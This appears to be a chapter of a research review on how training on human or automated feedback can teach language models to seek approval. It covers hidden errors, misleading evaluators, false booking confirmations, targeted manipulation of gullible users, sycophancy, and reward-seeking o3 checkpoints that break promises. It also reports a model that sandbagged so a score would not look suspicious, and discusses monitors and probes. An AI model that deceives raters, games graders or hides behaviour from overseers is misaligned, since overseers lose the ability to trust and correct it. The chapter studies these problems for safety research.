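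Arena's estimate is about right for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a random error of roughly 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points above the average. Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1054. As Arena correctly points out, the margins of error overlap, so the two scores are consistent with each other. But a company that could publish only the 1069 would still have gained 15 points without improving its model, until new votes corrected the score.

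Arena stressed that it lists only the version a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response missed the main issue, which was that companies could pick the winning version and quietly drop the rest. According to The Decoder, Arena also disputed that entering several versions automatically gives a company an advantage.

The argument about luck leaves out why voters liked the winning version, which matters most for cheap feedback. If the 27 versions really differed, the one with the most votes was probably the one that voters liked best, and it will keep winning with new voters. Arena likewise argues that its site helps companies find their best models, "and that is a good thing." The company has found a better model if voters liked the version for its correct and useful answers. If they liked it for its emojis and friendly manner, the company has selected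 the version that best satisfies the voters' shortcut, as best-of-N does with single responses.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data improves a model's performance. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, the 112% gain highlighted in the paper. Arena objects, fairly, that this can't be read as a gain on the leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge and no human votes. The experiment also can't show whether the model learned what Arena's visitors tend to ask, what sort of answer pleases a judge, or both. Learning what visitors ask would be useful to anyone with similar questions.

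Access to the data is uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%. They and Arena also disagree about the share that goes to open models, which Arena puts at 40.9% and says the paper puts at 8.8%. This disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models that only publish their parameters (29.7%), and the two figures add up to nearly the same share as Arena's.

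Arena promised to state openly that companies may test several versions, to mark the models it retires, and to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. It did not adopt the proposal by Singh and colleagues to publish every score, including those of versions a company decides not to release. The provisional label would address lucky scores but not the voters' shortcuts. In 2026 the votes still looked risky to train on, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a preference for agreement in them.

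## Do models learn to mislead the people who rate them?

Raters who reward copied sentences or a friendly manner can see what they are rewarding. But if a model does part of its work out of their sight, training can also reward it for hiding its mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens, assuming raters who judge sensibly but see only part of what the model did.

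### A hidden error can earn a better rating than an admitted one

In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the CUDA installation, so that a failure leaves nothing in the log. Users dislike hidden failures, so suppose a hidden failure subtracts one more point than a visible one.

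A log that mentions only the driver could then mean either that the agent stopped there or that it failed and hid the failure. A rater who thinks these are equally likely rates the log at the average of the two outcomes' values, (1 − 5) / 2 = −2.

| What the agent did | True value | What the log shows | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed both | 11 | Two successes | 11 |
| Failed and showed the error | −4 | One success, one error | −4 |
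| Failed and hid the error | −5 | One success | −2 |
| Stopped after the driver | 1 | One success | −2 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table, but it gets a better rating than the admitted failure. When the installation works, suppressing errors doesn't lower the agent's rating, because the success message still appears. If the installation works half the time, an agent that shows its errors averages 3.5 points in both actual value and ratings. An agent that hides them averages 3 points in value but 4.5 in ratings, so training on the ratings favours hiding errors.

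This rater already suspects a hidden failure half the time. Hiding failures would stop improving the model's ratings only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a log with no reported failure meant a hidden one.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define an outcome's overestimation error as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it does not. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher. In the example, the overestimation error averages 1.5 points for the agent that hides errors and zero for the one that shows them.

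Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent ought to stop after the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would rate stopping at −4.4. An agent that attempts the installation openly, and usually fails, averages −2.5. Training therefore favours an attempt that isn't worthwhile, mainly because it shows the rater that the agent isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the policy makes the rater underestimate it less but achieves a worse real result.

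They prove that, in their setting, if the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so apparent value minus true value increases. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the overestimate must have grown, the underestimate must have shrunk, or both.

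The proof assumes unlimited ratings and training that finds the policy that looks best to raters, so it shows that an incentive to mislead exists but not how often real training produces that behavior. A developer who knew exactly what the rater would conclude from each log could correct for this incentive, but nobody knows real raters' beliefs that precisely. In tests with simulated raters, the correction produced the best policy in three cases out of four. In the fourth, the ratings were consistent with more than one idea of what the rater wanted, and the agent kept hiding errors.

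### The experiment with real evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at misleading actual people. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, the model saw a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

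The feedback took little time to give, but it was not cheap, and the researchers screened the people who gave it. They hired 45 evaluators for the reading task and kept 35 after a training phase, dropping in particular those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students. A verdict on a reading question paid $3 if it was correct and $1.50 if it was wrong. A correct verdict on a program paid $9 if the student was fully confident, and a confident mistake paid $1.

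For the reading task, the team trained against two reward models in turn, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they used their proxy reward, which they gave to programs that passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced them.

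| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The false positive rate in the bottom row covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the trained model was not simply failing on questions that were harder to check.

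The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few susceptible people do not explain the result. Evaluators also did not put less effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes in the reading task whichever model they were judging, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540).

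Training made the model's arguments consistent and its invented evidence relevant. Before, it had sometimes defended one answer and then concluded in favour of the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students gave up reading them and relied on tests. One such program passed all four tests a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

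The researchers also trained models on the true reward, giving credit only for right answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This supports their view that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens before the model received it. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. GPT-4o was reasonably reliable for this check, since it picked the right answer at least 92% of the time when given the whole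 passage.

The reward models had even less information. During training they received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it against the text.

This left the model little to learn except how to argue. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B on 88.5% of questions before reinforcement learning.

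They then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena ratings. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, had the model argue before answering, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. Their prompts also marked which quotations matched the story word for word, which makes invented evidence easier to penalise. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%. (Their published training curve runs from 36% to 70%, so the end point is more certain than the start.)

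The missing text does not explain everything. Chandna and colleagues also restored the cut text while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the result did not meet their definition of reward hacking. They write at one point that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but this test suggests that the choice of model or another of their changes also mattered. Their definition is also narrower than the original concern, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may still be learning to sound more convincing. Finding out would require a study with people.

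### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the re-examination (2025). They say that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies, unlike the largest labs, cannot afford to train on long texts. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

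Their defence of the reward model is partly convincing. Cheap feedback can realistically come from a rater who judges an argument without opening the source, and a reward model without access to the source is a fair imitation of that rater. But the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier research cited as a precedent had other information to help them.

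Shortening the story for the model being trained is harder to defend, because a developer with hurried raters would still let the model read the whole story it was answering questions about.

Chandna and colleagues also say that the original paper never mentions these choices. Its appendix does list the inputs used in training, but leaves out the passage. It also leaves the passage out of what it lists as the model's own inputs, although the model received part of it, so the list may just be shorthand. A reader could not have worked out the real arrangement from the list.

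### What survives

The finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained still stands, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. But the reading experiment can no longer be taken to show what an ordinary training process does. It shows that a model gets better at arguing when it usually cannot find the right answer and its reward does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

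The repaired experiment suggests that a model will learn to answer correctly when it can, but this evidence is also limited, because it covers only one of the two reading rewards and none of the programming task. It also leaves the original question open, because the repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time and nobody has tested whether those wrong answers had become more convincing.

The programming result is in better shape. The code did cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But in the forum version of their article Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The models trained on the true reward point the same way. If the length limits were mainly to blame, those models should have misled students about as much,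 and they did not. (This assumes that Wen and colleagues kept the same limits in both cases, which they do not say.)

However, the study had only ten students, and the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The result may also have a simple explanation. Training rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, and the students checked programs with a few easy tests, so programs that were right on easy inputs and wrong on others passed both checks. The checks did fail, but this could happen without the model learning anything about people. A developer could reduce the problem by adding harder tests to the reward.

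### Training on feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already helped lead a study of that incentive in a different setting. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models.

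One of their scenarios is much like the example with the hidden installation error. A user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In other scenarios it learned to encourage drug use or theft, to leave out the risks of something the user was considering, and to agree with extreme political views. The starting model, Llama 3 8B, had already had safety training and at first did almost none of this. The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

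Williams and colleagues then switched to mostly sensible users, so that in conversations resembling therapy only 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging something harmful. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the 2% from background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or dependent on it, though the team reports that the effect did not depend on that particular hint.

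Ratings from the sensible 98% of users could not offset those from the other 2%. When the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, the model can treat the 2% differently, and the 98% never rate those conversations. Paid raters are usually safer, because the model has no information about them and can only learn what works on raters in general. Raters who hold their own conversations with the model are an exception.

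Such behaviour is easy to miss. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2% of its users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no examples. A standard test may never detect the behaviour, however long the test is, if its questions lack the cues that trigger it. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

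The remedies the team tried were unreliable. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it did improve the test scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

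These results come from simulated users. The researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble, and they describe one of them, in which users have a good experience after doing something harmful, as unrealistic. The study therefore can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. Its most useful result is that a small number of users who reward it may be enough for a chatbot to learn it, if the chatbot can recognise them. The flattery after OpenAI's GPT-4o update was much less targeted at particular users, and people noticed it within days.

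### Where sycophancy enters

If models learned sycophancy from human ratings, one might expect it to appear only when developers start training on those ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for it at each available stage, starting with the pretrained models. They tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families.

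They distinguish between deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and answering correctly but then giving way when the user objects. Other studies often combine the two.

To measure deference, they compared how far a false claim moves the model with how sure the model was beforehand. Both are in log-odds, the scale the Bradley-Terry formula uses for reward differences. If a model prefers the right answer by 3 points, a false claim that moves it by 2 doesn't change its answer, but the same claim would if the model had preferred the right answer by only 1. A model can therefore change its answer less often without giving the user's opinion any less weight.

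Every pretrained model already deferred more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly preserved this ranking of sources. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the claim that had more influence on the pretrained model also had more influence on the released one. The released models changed their answers less often, but largely because they had become more confident in them.

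Models mostly started giving in to users' objections after pretraining. When Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pretrained models usually kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had been least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most confident in. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer instead, models that had been through later training switched to it between 61% and 100% of the time.

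The models already had this habit after learning to imitate good answers, before any preference training. The effect of later training depended on the developer's recipe. Preference training reduced the habit in the Tülu 3 family, while each further stage increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

Ratings are therefore not the only source of sycophancy, and preference training does not always make it worse. This fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which training strengthens a habit when the reward favours it and weakens it otherwise. The results also help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Yao and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Perez and others found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency, while other studies measured how models respond to objections and traced the behaviour to later training.

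We can't tell from comparing the training stages how much of the effect comes from cheap human ratings. A model may imitate answers from chatbots that were themselves trained on ratings, and preference data doesn't always come from people (GPT-4o supplied some of it for Tülu 3). The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently. Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement in human ratings, and that preference remains a plausible contributor.

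### Misleading without meaning to

An output misleads if it leaves people with a false belief, which researchers can measure by counting how often evaluators accept incorrect outputs. To intend to mislead, a model would also have to represent what is true and what the rater will believe, and produce the output because the two differ. Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation does not require intention, so the simulated robotic hand would qualify.

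The reading experiment is also poor evidence that the model intended to mislead, because in most cases it had not been given enough of the story to determine the right answer, so it can't have been hiding it. The model did invent supporting quotations, but a model that has learned what a good argument looks like may do this without representing that the reader will be fooled.

The booking scenario comes closer, because the error message was in the text the chatbot had just received. Even so, training may only have strengthened the habit of announcing success at that point in a conversation.

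Williams and colleagues also asked their trained models to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. The models almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and quite often proposed manipulating the user for the same supposed benefit. If that reasoning reflects how the models arrived at their replies, it suggests that the manipulation was intentional. But written reasoning can also justify a reply that the model would have given anyway, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

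A person who relies on a false booking confirmation misses the flight whether the model produced it out of habit or because it believed raters couldn't see the error. The difference matters more to the developer. A habit should continue even when raters can suddenly see the error messages, which makes it easy to catch, whereas a model that acts on its beliefs about what raters can see would behave well while they are looking.

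## How can one tell that a model is seeking approval?

A model that seeks approval and a model that does the task behave alike whenever the rater approves of the right answer. Suppose a rater would approve the right answer to 95 of 100 questions, and a particular wrong answer to the other five. A model that always answers correctly gets 95 approvals, while a model that always gives the answer the rater will approve gets 100, so the rater's scores wrongly rank the approval-seeking model higher.

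A test therefore needs cases where winning approval conflicts with doing the task well, as it does on those five questions. Researchers can look for such cases among ordinary answers, or create them by changing what the user wants to hear or what the model believes its evaluator rewards.

### Pleasing users and satisfying graders

The evaluator may be the user in the conversation or the grader, the process that scores the model's outputs in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes a test in which a user asked for an odd number but metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model saved late in a training run disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

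When a chatbot is trained on thumbs-up ratings, the grader predicts what users will like, so it mostly rewards what users want. In training on programming tasks, the grader is often a set of unit tests, and no user is involved. A model can therefore show little flattery in tests and still do what its grader rewards when the user wants something else. Training against flattery may even produce such a model, if the model learns only that this grader gives flattery low scores.

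### Changing only the user's opinion

The simplest test is to ask the same question twice, changing only the view the user expresses or whether the user claims to have written the work under discussion. A consistent change in the answer must then come from that detail.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses two tests of this kind. In one, the user objects to an answer and suggests another, with a remark such as "I think it's...". The score is the rate of regressive sycophancy, the share of correct answers that the model abandons for wrong ones. Progressive sycophancy is a change from a wrong answer to a correct one. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, then gives up 14 of those answers under pressure and corrects 15 of its 30 mistakes. Its regressive rate is 20% and its progressive rate is 50%, but its accuracy rises only from 70% to 71%, so a researcher who compared only accuracy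 would miss nearly all of these changes.

In the other test, users describe their background and beliefs, present an argument about politics, philosophy or language technology, and ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model takes the user's side. A model with fixed opinions would score 50% if users were evenly divided, but 80% if 80% of them happened to share its opinions, so each question should be put to users on both sides.

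*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) uses a benchmark called ELEPHANT for personal disputes. An AI judge decides whether a reply validates the user, avoids direct disagreement, or accepts the user's assumptions without question. The benchmark also includes Reddit disputes in two versions, the original and one told from the other side. Comparing the replies to both versions reveals whether a model sides with whoever is speaking, even if either reply would look reasonable alone.

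Models still often score high on these tests. In the 2026 tests by Yao and colleagues, released models gave in more than half the time when the user suggested a specific wrong answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked "are you sure?" The two results are hard to compare because suggesting an answer gives the model more to agree with than only asking whether it is sure.

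Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, have become slightly more common. Both changes would count as progress on a test that only measures how often the model agrees.

A model can look more sycophantic than it is if, for example, it agrees with a false claim because it doesn't know the answer. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) therefore keeps only facts for which a model accepts the true statement and rejects the false one. This removes most of the facts the model doesn't know, although a model that guessed at random would pass both checks for a quarter of them.

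Models also change some answers for no particular reason, so most tests need a control, such as a neutral request to answer again. If a model changes 8% of its answers after that request and 20% after an objection, the objection accounts for about 12 percentage points.

A model may also agree with a user because the user is right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a test that labels every claim by whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is. Every model gets the same fixed conversation before the test question, so the comparisons are paired.

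Wording is a harder problem to solve. *SyPS* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether it was wrong to want payment for emotional labour. The model sided against the user when the question was worded neutrally, but with the user when the wording sought validation. Earlier work cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* found that measured sycophancy also changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. A company that tested only one wording could honestly report a low score for a model that flatters users who phrase things differently.

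Even a well-controlled test of this kind measures only deference to users. It cannot show whether the model is predicting what the user will approve of or has just picked up a habit of agreeing, and it does not test what the model would do for a grader.

### Comparing quick approval with careful checking

A second method measures whether training has made wrong answers more convincing. Researchers mix answers from before and after training and hide which model each came from. Hurried raters judge the answers under the usual conditions, and then experts with enough time, or an automatic test, check whether the same answers are correct.

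Suppose hurried raters approve 60% of a model's answers before training and 75% after, while careful checking finds that 50% are correct both times. The gap between approval and accuracy has grown from 10 points to 25, and the rise in approval doesn't reflect any improvement in correctness.

The size of the sample matters. If w is the share of answers on which the hurried raters' verdict is wrong, and n is the number of answers checked, the sampling error of the gap is:

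standard error = √((w − gap²) / n)

This calculation assumes that the hurried verdicts are unrelated to correctness, so half of them are wrong. With 400 answers from each model, the standard error of the gap is 3.5 points before training and 3.3 after. The standard error of the change in the gap is 4.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 9 points either way, so the gap has grown by between 6 and 24 points. With only 100 answers from each model, the margin would be 19 points, and the same result could easily be chance.

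The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this design, and its gap grew by roughly 14 points. With 250 questions and the error rates they report, the formula gives a margin of up to 11 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the verdicts as independent, but they came from only ten students.

The gap equals the share of answers that raters wrongly approve minus the share they wrongly reject, so it would be zero if raters made both mistakes equally often. Researchers should therefore report the two shares separately. They should also collect both sets of verdicts at the same time, since more lenient raters in the second round would widen the gap even if the model had not changed.

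The careful checkers can be fooled too. In the example above, suppose training made the answers sound more expert, so the checkers wrongly passed an extra 10% of them. Measured accuracy would rise from 50% to 60%, and the gap would appear to grow by 5 points instead of 15. Where possible, the check should use an outcome, such as whether a program runs. Asking hurried raters to justify their verdicts is no substitute, since Wu's raters readily justified choices they had not made.

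A growing gap means that people approve more wrong answers, which matters whatever the cause. But the gap doesn't show how the model came to produce those answers, and a model that follows its grader closely would have no gap if the grader were accurate. One has to change what such a model believes about the grader to find out whether it is following the grader or doing the task.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

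Højmark and colleagues count behavior as reward-seeking if the model would have acted differently had it believed that its grader rewarded something else. To test for this, they fine-tune two copies of the same model on documents that give opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then compare what the copies do.

Their basic version uses programming style choices that have no right answer. In Python, for example, one can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. An AI model writes about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. For the first copy, half of the documents describe an OpenAI grader that rewards comprehensions, and the other half describe users who prefer loops. The second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks that don't mention anyone's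 preferences. If the first copy uses comprehensions much more often than the second, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

The documents have to describe what both the grader and the users want. If they covered only the grader, the model might infer that users want the same thing and adopt the grader's style to help them. This happened in early trials. One model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. The documents also never describe an AI model acting on a preference, because the copies might imitate it.

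Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work than fine-tuning. But a model would probably not believe an odd claim in its prompt, such as a decree from OpenAI's executives about loops, whereas fine-tuning on documents can make it act as though the claim were true. Models may also recognise any of the tests described here and behave differently as a result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tentatively found this effect when one added line about testing cut a model's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%.

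Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to favour the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For instance, the version trained to favour the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users did not than when the preferences were reversed.

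On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think the training worked least well on this version, and point out that the original model already favoured the grader. Training did move the results towards users, as it should have. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at measuring how much a model seeks reward.

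### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

The team then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later checkpoints followed the grader more than the early ones. The results changed comparatively little in the pairings without the grader. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints had just become better at learning from documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

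In a test of honesty, one copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
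|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. Each figure comes from roughly 300 attempts, so the sampling error is about 7 points either way for the early difference and smaller for the late one. This error does not include any variation that might come from repeating the fine-tuning. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

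In one attempt the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against lying, then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail it for stopping. It decided to make the promise and break it, and wrote "This is explicit deception".

The copy that learned that the leadership demanded honesty broke its promise 87% of the time, about as often as the late checkpoint did before the fine-tuning, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty. The copy that learned that the grader rewarded honesty became honest in 91% of attempts. For a developer, this is perhaps more worrying than if the documents had caused the dishonesty, because the model's good behaviour depended on what it thought the grader would reward.

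The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with unit tests as the only reward. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The team compared each model with its original version on the choice between comprehensions and loops, averaging over the three parties that the grader could conflict with. The shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward more strongly. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than editing test files.

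All the graders in this study were automated. The results are good evidence that training against automatic checks can produce reward-seeking, but we can't tell from them whether training on human ratings does the same. The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, unlike the model OpenAI released. The trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks.

A null result would be hard to interpret, because the implanted belief may be too shallow to affect behaviour. The two copies would then act alike, and the test would miss a reward-seeking model. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and the models did not always recall the invented facts in complicated tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.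 This was meant to keep learning to hack from leading to wider misconduct, but it did not. Shallow beliefs are a poor explanation for a difference as large as 78 points, though.

The same design could test for the effects of cheap feedback. One copy of a chatbot would learn that hurried raters approve of confident answers while users want honest doubt, and the other would learn that the raters approve of honest doubt while users want confident answers. If the first copy then expressed less doubt than the second about questions it often got wrong, that would show its answers depended on what it had learned about its raters.

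### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they write about the grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, and final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model's actions were aimed at the grader but its reasoning didn't mention it. A model can also speculate about its grader and then do the task normally, so such reasoning doesn't prove that the model is seeking approval.

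Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites a similar finding by OpenAI that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers could make the problem worse by penalising remarks about graders, because a model may learn to omit the remarks while otherwise behaving as before.

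### Reading internal activity

Researchers can instead examine the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, for instance with a linear probe like the one Papadatos and Freedman used to penalise sycophancy.

Good examples for training a sycophancy probe are hard to choose. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* uses pairs of conversations in which a user asks which party a politician belongs to and suggests an answer, and the assistant agrees. In one version the suggestion is correct, and in the other it is the Nazi Party. The user's tone and the assistant's reply are the same in both, so the probe can't succeed by relying on a pushy user or an agreeable phrase. But it could succeed by detecting that the claim is false, whether or not the model is giving in to the user. One way to check would be to run the probe on conversations in which the assistant corrects the false claim. If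 it still classifies them as sycophantic, it has learned to detect falsehood.

A probe that works on one kind of model can also fail on another. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had detected models deliberately trained to misbehave, but it did not generalize to their own models, which had learned to mislead through RLHF.

Anthropic has looked for representations of graders in this way, and Højmark and colleagues summarise the results. In around 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Even a low rate of false alarms could distort a figure this small. If the model were really aware of a grader in 4% of episodes, and the monitor caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would flag 5.1% of episodes, and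 more than a third of those flags would be mistakes.

The evidence from Claude Fable 5 is stronger because Anthropic intervened on the model's representation of the grader as well as observing it. Probes showed that the model represented environments that were easy to hack differently from those that were hard to hack. This distinction grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic steered the model's internal activity away from the grader representation, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training, which suggests that the representation was helping it score well. But steering can also make a model worse at everything, so a careful test would compare the result with the effect of an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. Some awareness of the grader may also be harmless, since a programmer who knows which tests will run can use that knowledge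 to do the job properly.

A probe finds only what its designers thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a more open-ended method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model learns to turn a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity. During Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

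This training does not directly require the descriptions to be true as a human reader would understand them. A description might include plausible but invented details alongside those that help rebuild the snapshot, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

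### Planting an objective and trying to find it

It is hard to tell whether a method for detecting approval-seeking has worked on an ordinary model, because nobody knows whether the model seeks approval. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular objective and asking investigators who don't know the objective to find it.

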